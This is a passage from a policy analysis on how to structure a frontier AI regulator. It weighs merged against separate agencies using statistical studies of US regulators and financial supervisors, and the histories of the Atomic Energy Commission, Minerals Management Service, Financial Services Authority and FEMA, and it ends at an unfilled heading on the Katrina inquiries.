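The choice between a merger and separate agencies depends on two quantities that none of these models supplies. The first is how much work the oversight of AI, biology and cybersecurity has in common, and how much of that work agencies could share through secondees or a joint laboratory without merging. Only the remainder counts as a saving from merger. The second is how much the head of a combined agency would undervalue the prevention of rare disasters compared with the head of a separate one. In the illustration, a saving of 5% justifies a merger on total value if the head gives prevention a weight of 0.8, but falls well short if the weight is 0.5. Estimating both quantities requires evidence on the daily work of specialists in these fields and on how agencies with one mission and with several have performed.

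## Statistical comparisons of agencies with one mission and with several

No frontier AI regulator has existed long enough to provide data on those two quantities, so the available numbers come from other agencies. Researchers have mostly asked the cruder question of whether agencies with several missions perform worse than agencies with one.

### American regulators and their ratings

From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office rated nearly every US federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). The questions covered a programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Because the office rated very different programmes on the same scale, scholars could use the ratings to compare whole agencies.

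Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, used these scores to test whether regulators do worse when they also have other work, such as collecting revenue or making grants. The book builds on Carrigan's 2012 dissertation, which covers 144 agencies and 1,062 programmes. Carrigan used only the results scores, which measured how far a programme had met its own goals, and gave better-funded programmes more weight in an agency's average.

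| Kind of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 |

A review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the mixed agencies 32% below the pure regulators. On these figures, the pure regulators are 32% above the mixed agencies, which means the mixed agencies are 24% below. Neither percentage is very reliable because there are only 11 pure regulators.

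The comparison between the 38 mixed agencies and all the others is firmer. After adjusting for funding and political leaning, Carrigan finds that mixed agencies scored 9.5 points lower. The gap is the same size when he compares agencies within the same department. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points.

The adjustment for politics matters because the ratings clearly reflected more than performance. The Bush administration was rating its own government, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher. The difference in reputation between the Labor and Interior departments was worth about 11 points, more than the penalty for mixing. Carrigan replies that such a bias would distort his result only if it coincided with mixing, and he controls for it anyway.

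Krause and Lewis (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, combined staff surveys, turnover and other data to estimate how well 135 US agencies functioned internally between 2002 and 2024. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.49 with the PART results scores, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. They didn't test whether the number of missions matters, and their rankings are mixed. The sprawling Department of Homeland Security is in the bottom ten and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is in the top ten, as critics of bundling would expect. But the Federal Election Commission, which has about as narrow a mission as an agency can have, came last, and the Federal Trade Commission, which handles both competition and consumer protection, came second.

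### Which combinations do the damage

Carrigan counted missions by type of programme rather than by technology. He classed an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. A body that only regulated AI and gene synthesis companies would therefore count as a pure regulator, the group with the highest scores. An AI agency that also funded AI research would count as mixed, even though AI was its only technology.

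He also checked whether agencies that combined other kinds of programmes had similarly lower scores. Agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal staff with other programmes scored 11 points lower. He found no statistically significant penalty for five other kinds of programme, including research and various grants, but this doesn't show that those combinations are harmless. Agencies that mixed lending with other work scored nearly 8 points lower, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out chance.

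Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse. He traces this largely to mission conflict, in which an agency must both support and restrain the same people or companies. Agencies with more programmes are more likely to face this conflict, and it leaves their staff unsure of the agency's priorities. A regulator that restrains AI companies and gene synthesis companies need not have this problem, but a cyber-defence agency might if it relied on AI companies for its best tools while also deciding whether they could release their models.

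There is much less evidence on agencies that combine several regulatory programmes, as Carrigan and Poole (2015) acknowledge in their research review, *Structuring Regulators*. They expect similar trade-offs, and point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has separate goals for air, water and waste as well as goals that cut across them. They add that the usual remedy, keeping divisions apart with different offices, professions and computer systems, can reduce confusion but may also lose the exchange of information that justified combining them. Separate bureaus with protected budgets, which performed best in the numerical illustration above, could have this problem.

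One of Carrigan's findings doesn't fit well with the theory of mission dilution. If visible work crowds out the rest, one side of a mixed agency should do well at the expense of the other. In his data both sides did about equally badly, with the regulatory programmes of mixed agencies averaging 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2. Perhaps confusion about priorities harms everything an agency does. Or perhaps dilution doesn't show up in the ratings, because they were based on each programme's stated goals, which may never have included the work that the agency neglects.

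### Countries that merged their financial supervisors

Financial supervision is the closest thing to a large natural experiment in giving one regulator several missions. Many countries used to have separate supervisors for banks, insurers and securities markets, but financial groups increasingly combined these businesses. Between 1995 and 2000, the share of conglomerates among the world's 500 largest financial institutions rose from 42% to 60%, and a supervisor who saw only the banking arm of such a group could miss risks elsewhere in it. By the end of 2004 there were 29 fully merged supervisors, while many countries had kept theirs separate. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank graded countries against international standards for all three sectors, so researchers could compare dozens of cases using the same standards.

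In *Is One Watchdog Better Than Three?*, IMF economists Čihák and Podpiera (2006) added up the grades for banking supervision in each of 65 countries, 12 of which had a merged supervisor, to form an index that runs from 30 to 120. Countries with merged supervisors scored about 14 points higher. They also tended to be richer, and rich countries tend to have better supervisors of every kind. Adjusting for income reduced the gap to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

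Čihák and Podpiera had data on insurance and securities supervision from 36 countries. Merged supervisors did better on 4 of the 8 aspects examined in those two sectors, even after adjusting for income, though 3 of the 4 results pass only a lenient statistical test. Merged supervisors' quality was also more even across banking, insurance and securities. Čihák and Podpiera suggest that merging may have raised standards in insurance and securities without lowering them in banking, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that a merger would weaken oversight of the stronger field. But they warn against concluding that merging caused any of these differences, because countries with good supervisors may be more likely to merge them.

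They also looked for savings from mergers. In 14 countries that merged their supervisors between 1998 and 2002, the number of supervisory staff grew by 16% from 1996 to 2003, compared with 23% across all 61 countries with data. The changes varied so much between countries that the 7-point gap means little. Some merged supervisors also took on extra duties, and the figures leave out support staff, where savings seem most likely. The data are therefore consistent with mergers saving nothing or saving more than the roughly 5% that mattered in the earlier illustration.

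A country can get a good grade for following international standards and still have an unstable banking system. Čihák and Podpiera found no sign that countries with merged supervisors had fewer banking crises, though they thought it too early to judge. In the financial crisis two years later, Iceland, Ireland and the United Kingdom, all on Čihák and Podpiera's list of countries with a single supervisor, had severe banking crises. So did the United States, which had several separate supervisors. The United Kingdom later broke up its single supervisor.

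The crisis also let researchers use real failures as their measure. For instance, Melecky and Podpiera (2015), in *Placing Bank Supervision in the Central Bank*, used it to study whether financial stability benefits when the central bank also supervises individual banks. This is a different kind of merger, because it joins the supervision of single firms to responsibility for the whole system. But the study shows that a proper test of prevention requires a disaster that strikes many countries with different arrangements at about the same time, and nobody should want that kind of evidence about frontier AI.

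Finance is a closer analogy for some of the duties a government might merge than for others. A frontier model resembles a conglomerate in that one company's product creates risks in several fields. A tester who looks only at hacking could miss the information the model can give about biological viruses, which supports having one agency test the whole model. The analogy is much weaker for regulating gene synthesis companies or brain implants. Banks and insurers hold overlapping assets and often belong to the same group, so understanding one balance sheet helps a supervisor understand the next. Gene synthesis companies and AI companies are usually separate firms, and an official learns little about one by inspecting the other. Even within finance, Čihák and Podpiera doubt that complete integration is always possible, because judging a bank's credit risk is so unlike protecting a pension fund's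 customers.

### What reorganising costs

Britain has the best records of what reorganising government costs, although its auditors think they are poor. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government* (2010) counted more than 90 reorganisations in about four years and surveyed the 51 most significant. These cost £780 million, or about £15 million each, mainly for staff, computer systems and property. The true figure is higher because the estimate omits some direct and indirect costs. No department had set measures for tracking the benefits, so the auditors could not say whether any of the money was well spent.

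The Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019) put the direct costs of a new department at £15 million or more, with "a further estimated cost of up to £34 million" once lost productivity is included. Johnstone (2019), in *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments*, treats the £34 million as the total, which would put lost productivity at £19 million. Johnstone also reports an estimate of over £170 million for the Department for Work and Pensions.

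Departments tend to underestimate the cost of reorganisation. When the British government abolished or restructured many public bodies after 2010, departments expected the transition to cost £425 million, but the National Audit Office's *Reorganising central government bodies* (2012) put the cost at £830 million or more. Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* reports that the 2020 merger of Britain's foreign and development ministries cost at least £24.7 million, and that turnover among Grade 6 officials, who rank just below the senior civil service, nearly doubled.

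For a frontier AI regulator, the turnover is probably more worrying than the cost. According to Dunton, the Institute's productivity estimate assumes that a fifth of the staff lose a fifth of their output for ten months. In an agency with 200 specialists, that comes to less than seven person-years of work, which is tolerable. Losing 20 of those specialists for good would be much worse, because such people are scarce. After Australia merged its financial supervisors in 1998, the new agency lost experienced staff and the quality of supervision suffered for a time, according to a review cited by Čihák and Podpiera.

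These costs are a reason to leave staff in their existing organisations and use secondees and shared laboratories. They don't favour a single-mission agency over a combined one, because a new AI agency that took testers from a standards institute and cyber specialists from a security agency would also disrupt both organisations.

### Hard problems and rare disasters

Legislatures don't assign missions at random, and an agency may have several because its problem is unusually complicated. Such an agency would score badly under any arrangement. Carrigan considers a related possibility, that governments break up their worst mixed agencies. The survivors would then look better than mixed agencies really are, so his estimate would be too small. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about reorganisation, but not to the one about complicated problems. Comparing agencies within one department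 helps a little. Following the same agencies before and after a change would help much more, but the ratings don't allow it because the budget office re-rated only some programmes each year. Carrigan thinks that combining conflicting duties can sometimes be the better choice, when the tasks behind them need close coordination, and his study of the American offshore drilling regulator is partly an argument for this.

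The ratings are also weak evidence about disasters, because an AI regulator could get an excellent score for meeting its testing deadlines while its tests missed the one AI ability that could cause a disaster. Krause and Lewis tried to measure how agencies function instead of outcomes, to keep luck out of their own estimates.

Counting the disasters themselves would not solve this, because there are too few. Suppose that a single-mission regulator has a 2% chance of a catastrophe in its field each year, and that combining missions doubles it to 4%. Over the seven years of the PART ratings, a single-mission regulator would have an 87% chance of no catastrophe, and a combined regulator would still have a 75% chance. With 38 regulators of each kind, we would expect about 5 catastrophes in the single-mission group and 11 in the combined group, but chance alone would produce a split at least that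 uneven about one time in five. Frontier AI will have far fewer regulators than that, only a handful worldwide.

The finding about agencies that both support and restrain the same companies is the most likely to apply to AI, because the effect works through confusion among staff, which surveys can detect long before any disaster. In Carrigan's data, 29% of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at the other agencies. This difference is small and explains only part of the gap in scores. The finding is a reason to be wary of asking an AI regulator to promote the AI industry as well. The statistics provide almost no evidence on whether the same regulator would prevent fewer disasters if it also oversaw DNA screening.

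## Histories of agencies whose conflicting duties were separated

Ratings can show that agencies with mixed duties tend to do worse, but explaining why requires the records of particular agencies. Three agencies have unusually full records. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power. The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies and regulated their safety. Britain's Financial Services Authority supervised both the soundness of banks and their treatment of customers. Governments broke up all three after something had gone wrong, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often combined agencies fail. They are better evidence of how the failures happened and whether separation helped.

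### Telling conflict from dilution

Mission conflict and mission dilution are hard to tell apart from the outside, because in both cases an agency does one of its duties badly. An agency with only one duty can also do it badly if it pays too little to hire good staff or if politicians want it to go easy on an industry. An agency's records can help distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What would help |
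|---|---|---|
| Mission conflict | Officials went easy on one duty because doing it well would have hurt another | Giving one of the duties to somebody else |
| Mission dilution | One duty got little money, staff or leadership time, though nobody wanted it done badly | A protected budget, or a separate agency |
| A cause unrelated to the combination | The same failure occurs in agencies with one duty, or continues after a split | Better pay, stronger powers or political support |

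A rough test of whether conflict or dilution caused the neglect of a duty is to imagine doubling that duty's budget. The problem was conflict if officials would still have held back, and dilution if they would have used the money to do the job properly. Most failures have more than one cause, so the test is better for ranking the explanations than for choosing only one.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

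Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, which then meant mainly weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage these companies and to protect the public from the hazards. Strict safety rules would raise the costs of an industry the AEC was trying to start. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1955 that the benefits of nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

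The conflict affected a licensing decision within two years. A group of companies wanted to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental design, near Detroit. In June 1956 the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advised that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. The AEC issued a construction permit that August anyway and refused to publish the advice. More money would not have changed this decision, because the commissioners had already read the experts' completed work. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to report publicly. Part of the Fermi reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

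Safety research at the AEC had a similar problem, because the office that developed new reactors also controlled the money for studying the safety of existing ones. The office's director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses. Small-scale tests around 1970 raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating core. The AEC began hearings on the question in 1972, and some of its own specialists testified that they did not trust the official safety criteria.

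Regulatory attention at the AEC was also diluted. Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that later took over nuclear safety, report in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* that the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. A boom in reactor orders caused most of this gap and would have strained a single-mission agency as well.

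No major accident preceded the split of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), so the blame came from courts, hearings and critics. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC's approach to environmental reviews made a mockery of the law. The AEC had tried an internal remedy in 1961, when it gave its regulatory staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners. But the commissioners were still responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and they made the final decisions.

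The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The 1973 oil embargo had made Congress eager for a stronger energy research agency, so safety was only one of the reasons for the split.

Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it neglected the safety of plants already running. Dilution therefore occurred even inside an agency with a single mission. Much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict, the NRC favoured licensing, where the results were visible and applicants were waiting.

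A later case is harder to blame on habits inherited from the AEC, because the NRC had by then regulated nuclear power for more than 25 years without a duty to promote it. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the NRC agreed to let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense.

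The AEC is still the clearest example of mission conflict among the three agencies. Splitting it probably helped, because NRC commissioners were not accountable for how many reactors the country built. But regulators can sympathise with an industry even when they have no legal duty to promote it.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) was created in 1982 to combine offshore oil responsibilities that had been divided between two agencies in the Interior Department. One leased out the tracts, and the other, the US Geological Survey, supervised the leases and collected the royalties. Carrigan describes the disputes over jurisdiction and the application backlogs that resulted. The Survey's scientific staff were also bad at collecting royalties, and an independent commission estimated that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. A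 House committee that supported the creation of MMS complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" under the earlier system.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) handled leasing, revenue collection and safety for the same offshore companies. More leasing led to more drilling and eventually to more revenue, while an inspector who stopped work on a well delayed both the drilling and the revenue.

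On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) already had a poor reputation. Carrigan recounts that staff in its programme for taking royalties in oil instead of cash had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. Inspectors at its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had gone on hunting and fishing trips with people from the industry until about 2007. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

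President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. In a passage on regulatory failures that the blog Landowner Law (2011) reprinted, the commission criticised MMS for leaving many critical drilling decisions to the companies. For example, no rule required a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is holding back oil and gas. The crew misread such a test shortly before the explosion. The commission also blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting tighter rules or failing to support the funding and training regulators needed.

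The commission did find a conflict of missions. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office, quotes the commission's conclusion that giving one office both leasing and safety led to "internal tensions and a confusion of goals." The commission's leading recommendation, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, was a safety agency completely separate from leasing. But the chapter *Safety is not proprietary* makes clear that the commission thought a change in the companies' safety culture mattered most.

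The commission also reported that from 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, according to the legal scholar Weaver. It thought the most likely reason was the difference in regulatory systems. That supports the view that American regulation was failing, but Europe differed in several ways. Britain, for instance, had taken offshore safety away from its energy department after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, and had also begun to require each operator to make a written case that its installation was safe.

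Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the break-up of MMS a month after the explosion, without waiting for the commission, citing "three distinct and conflicting missions" (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

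### Carrigan's contrary reading

Some accounts blame the spill almost entirely on MMS's combination of duties. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* argues that the 1982 merger led directly to the spill and that only its timing was uncertain. Carrigan also examined MMS in the dissertation that contains the ratings of mixed agencies cited above, and found that the supposed conflict between revenue and safety explains much less than these accounts claim.

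He first points out that the revenue division was based in Colorado, far from the Gulf, and used different computer systems from the offshore division. The offshore division did not pass on production data that the revenue auditors needed. It is hard to believe that its inspectors were neglecting safety to raise revenue when their division was making revenue harder to collect.

Congress's complaints are also evidence against the claim that MMS sacrificed safety for revenue. For most of the agency's life, critics in Congress attacked its revenue collection, while its offshore division had a good reputation and won awards. If MMS had put revenue ahead of safety, we would expect a good record on revenue and visible trouble on safety.

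Critics had also pointed out that from 1997 MMS could keep some of the money oil companies paid it, which seemed to reward lax regulation. Carrigan replies that this money came from rent on leases not yet producing oil, so approving drilling quickly would have reduced it. Congress also fixed the amount in advance, which meant MMS could not raise its budget by being lenient.

Carrigan's budget figures suggest dilution instead. Between 1983 and 1996, each extra dollar for revenue collection coincided with about two dollars less for the offshore division. After Congress let MMS keep some of the rent, the offshore budget grew by 34% in real terms over twelve years, but this only returned it to its 1986 level, and the division's safety programme grew more slowly than its leasing and environmental work. Twenty-seven years of budgets from one agency can't prove that the revenue division took money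 from safety. But they are consistent with royalty scandals drawing attention and money to revenue collection while the offshore division, which seemed to be doing well, went short of money.

Carrigan is less dismissive of the conflict between leasing and safety, both duties of the offshore division, than of the conflict between revenue and safety. He accepts that combining leasing and safety allowed MMS to favour development, but argues that it did so because presidents, Congress and the public wanted more oil, and that a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure. He doesn't deny that conflict between duties played some part in the disaster.

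Two other causes would have hurt any regulator. The first was hiring, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described as a large problem at MMS in testimony reported by Oil & Gas Journal's *Politics and the MMS*. The second was personal closeness to the industry, since an inspector who goes fishing with a rig manager has a conflict of interest whatever else the agency does. *Testimony of Danielle Brian before Subcommittee on Energy and Mineral Resources* supported splitting the agency but warned that this wouldn't fix its relationship with the oil companies.

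The record of the separate safety bureau supports the doubters, because an agency created to concentrate on safety was still neglecting preparation for a rare disaster. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2026) finds that the bureau's rules for companies' oil spill response plans date from 1997. The bureau began to update them soon after it opened in 2011, but in May 2026 a proposal that included the lessons of Deepwater Horizon was stuck inside the Interior Department. The bureau met its target for the most valuable unannounced spill exercises only once in seven years, and it was doing fewer checks than in 2019, partly because it lacked staff.

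The absence of another spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon since the split is very weak evidence that the split reduced the risk. MMS had one such disaster in 28 years. If the annual risk had stayed at one in 28, the chance of no such spill in the next 15 years would have been about 58%.

### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over banking supervision from the Bank of England in 1998, and from late 2001 it regulated most of the financial industry. It was responsible for both prudential supervision (checking that banks had enough capital and ready cash to survive losses) and conduct supervision (making banks treat their customers fairly).

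These duties can conflict. If a bank has sold customers a worthless insurance policy, a conduct supervisor will want it to pay compensation, but a prudential supervisor may worry whether the bank can afford it. Before the 2008 crisis, the bigger problem was that conduct work attracted more attention. Mistreated customers complained to the FSA, newspapers and members of parliament, while the banks were making large profits and looked safe.

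Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the loans, and in September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. The FSA's internal audit report, *The Supervision of Northern Rock* (2008), found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about its dependence on market funding, that senior FSA managers had not checked the supervisors' work, and that the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank. From January 2005 to August 2007, supervisors held eight regular meetings with Northern Rock, compared with an average of 74 for the largest retail banks. A full risk assessment was due only every three years.

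The auditors found that busy staff had paid Northern Rock little attention. They did not find that anyone had gone easy on the bank to protect the FSA's work for consumers, so this does not look like a conflict between duties. The FSA responded mainly by hiring more supervisors and watching them more closely.

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a far larger failure, and the government eventually put £45.5 billion into it. In *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA blamed poor decisions by the bank's management, including buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO after very limited checks. It also blamed international rules that let banks operate with too little capital. The FSA criticized itself too, reporting that only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks.

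That figure is some of the best direct evidence of diluted attention at any regulator, because it comes from the leadership's own agenda and covers the 19 months before the crisis, when attention could have done the most good. It doesn't show that a separate prudential regulator would have used the time well. The same report describes sustained political pressure on the FSA to use a "light touch" and protect London's position as a financial centre. It also says that people would have accused the FSA of being heavy-handed if it had demanded more capital before the crisis.

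The Netherlands had kept prudential and conduct supervision in separate institutions since 2002, yet it still had to rescue several large financial companies in 2008. Australia had a similar division and came through well, but its banks also had less exposure to the American mortgage market. The British failure therefore seems to have come from a combination of dilution, weak capital rules and political pressure, with little sign of mission conflict.

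In April 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct. The two duties still conflict, but each now has a regulator to argue for it. The law requires the regulators to coordinate and lets the prudential regulator block some FCA actions that could threaten financial stability or cause a disorderly failure.

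Banks hold much more capital than they did in 2007, but international rules tightened in the same years, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from the split. On the conduct side, London Capital & Finance collapsed in 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors. An independent investigation by Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge, found that the FCA had failed to supervise the company effectively. Staff had treated warnings about its bonds as outside their responsibilities because the bonds were unregulated. The FCA no longer handled prudential supervision of the big banks but was still responsible for tens of thousands of firms, so it could neglect one much as the FSA had neglected Northern Rock.

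### What has changed since 2025

In the United States, both of the earlier separations have weakened. The NRC is still a separate agency, and the 1974 law still stands, but in May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to speed up the NRC's reactor licensing. The order states that very few reactors authorised since 1978 have entered service. This is accurate, though high building costs are part of the reason. A regulator with one mission can be too cautious as well as too lax, and the caution arises because it is blamed for accidents but not for lost electricity generation.

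Executive Order 14300 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhaul*, Domínguez, Camacho and Allen (2026) expected the new rules to follow the White House's goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, roughly four times today's capacity. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the changes increase speed, and the agency's *NRC Marks One Year of Modernization Under Presidential Order* (2026) maintains that they do not sacrifice safety.

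One of the new rules comes close to reversing the 1974 split. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* lets a company use an earlier authorisation to show that its reactor's safety features work. That authorisation can come from the military or from the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power. The applicant must still explain how the authorisation meets the NRC's requirements and account for any changes in design or location, and the NRC still makes the decision. But the executive order directs the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed. The NRC therefore has less reason to look for problems that the Energy Department might overlook because it wants a design to succeed.

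The advisory committee that objected to the Fermi reactor in 1956 is also getting a narrower role. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), an NRC rule announced in November will focus the committee's reviews on new designs and questions that matter for safety. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, and it may be a sensible use of scarce experts. But the committee's value will then depend on whether someone recognises in advance which questions are new or important.

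The offshore change is a more literal reversal. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites duplicated management and computer systems, overlapping workforces and too much effort spent on coordination. Revenue collection stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest. The order keeps the existing safety rules in force and requires a report on the inspection programme within a year.

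If Carrigan is right, separating leasing from safety matters more than separating revenue from safety. His evidence is strongest against a conflict between revenue and safety, but he accepts that MMS favoured development when it handled both leasing and safety. The department has nevertheless reunited leasing with safety and kept revenue separate. However, Carrigan also shows that leasing and safety staff need to coordinate closely, and the failures before 1982 are a real argument for the merger.

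The Interior Department also argues, only partly correctly, that reviews of Deepwater Horizon blamed companies for the disaster rather than the way MMS was organised. The national commission did call the failure of industry management the root cause, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) notes, but it also found government oversight inadequate and wanted safety kept apart from leasing.

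Opinion on the merger divides along similar lines. According to Rep. Jared Huffman's office, the commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless," while Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety. Burgum wants more inspectors, but the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20% while adding seabed mineral leasing to their work. This risks diluting the focus on safety however the agency is organised. Schuler (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* that the new agency released a proposed notice for a minerals lease sale within a week of its creation.

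In August the Interior Department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, reports that this was the Trump administration's second attempt. The first came when leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus under the same Interior Secretary, so the merger is probably not to blame for the proposal.

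### What carries over to frontier AI

The AEC and MMS cases apply most directly to an agency that must both promote and regulate AI, as some existing AI bodies do. If a government told its AI regulator to attract data centres, speed up the use of AI and decide whether new models are safe to release, holding back a model would hurt the regulator's efforts to promote AI and the companies it is trying to help. Refusing the Fermi permit would likewise have hurt the AEC's efforts to promote nuclear power.

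Joining AI safety to biosecurity is different. Testing whether a model helps with pathogens and inspecting DNA screening are both meant to keep pathogens out of the wrong hands, and good work on either makes the other easier. The FSA is the nearest precedent, since both of its main duties were protective. Its history suggests that the main danger would be inattention, perhaps with the board spending two years on DNA screening disputes and neglecting model testing. A legislature could watch for this by requiring the regulator to publish how its board divides its time and how often its staff meet each major company.

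The resemblance to the FSA ends if a regulator responsible for biosecurity must also help the biotechnology industry grow. It is also weaker for a cyber-defence agency that wants early use of AI models that can hack.

Separate bureaus with protected budgets might have kept the FSA's prudential staff from being short of resources, but they are a poor remedy for conflicting duties if the same leaders make the final decision, as the AEC's commissioners did after they gave the safety staff their own director. A government that wants to promote AI therefore has good reason to give that job to an agency other than the safety regulator, even if it puts AI safety and biosecurity together.

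## Histories of agencies that kept or gained several fields

The AEC, MMS and FSA were all broken up, so it is useful to compare them with agencies that took on extra fields and kept them. Four reorganisations, two American and two British, had very different results. Four cases are too few to show how often combining fields works, but they suggest when it is likely to work.

### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

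The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the American government's response to disasters. It was created in 1979, partly so that one organisation would prepare for disasters, respond to them and limit future damage. In March 2003 it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress assembled from 22 agencies after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The reorganisation also took work away from FEMA. President Bush had proposed that FEMA manage preparedness for terrorism, but Congress gave much of that job to another DHS office with a background in law enforcement. In late 2003 Tom Ridge, the Secretary of Homeland Security, decided to move most preparedness grants for states and cities to that office too. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, warned Ridge that separating preparedness from response could make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated",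 according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House select committee.

FEMA had used the grants to influence how states trained and planned. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) reports that after FEMA lost the grants, its regional staff had to divert travel money to attend state exercises. In fiscal 2005, almost three-quarters of grant money went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. New Orleans asked to spend its grant on cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues, and the federal office refused.

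Funding for natural disasters continued, however. Louisiana's main general preparedness grant rose from $4.0 million in 2000 to $5.8 million in 2005. Congress's auditors also found that 30 of the 36 capabilities DHS wanted local responders to have would be useful in both terrorist attacks and other emergencies.

FEMA's own budget is harder to judge. In March 2005 Brown complained that FEMA's baseline operating budget had shrunk by 14.8% since the merger, and that the agency had also lost $80 million in 2003 and $90 million in 2004. DHS officials denied cutting anything and said the money had followed functions that moved elsewhere, helped start up the department or gone unspent. The department's list of where the money went in 2004 partly supports both sides. Of about $89 million, $28 million went with the preparedness work and $22 million paid for audits and investigations of disaster spending.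 But about $39 million went to departmental management and shared services, so FEMA was helping to pay for the merger.

By August 2005, about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. The inspector general found that vacancies had increased since the merger but couldn't say by how much, because FEMA had recorded staffing baselines only since that January. William Carwile, who led the federal response in Mississippi, testified that FEMA once had a hand-picked national team of about 125 people who trained together. The team's funding stopped after 2002. In June 2004, senior response officials warned Brown in a memo that the emergency teams were unprepared, and the House committee found no sign that anyone acted on it.

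FEMA had also known since 2001 that a major hurricane in New Orleans was one of the three most likely catastrophes in the country. For fiscal 2005 it asked for $4.5 million to plan for disasters in five high-risk communities, but did not get the money. FEMA cut other programmes to pay for a planning exercise in July 2004, in which an imaginary Hurricane Pam flooded New Orleans. Its leaders never funded a second round, which would have covered transport, communications and security. The plan from the first round was still a draft when Hurricane Katrina hit.

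### What the Katrina inquiries concluded

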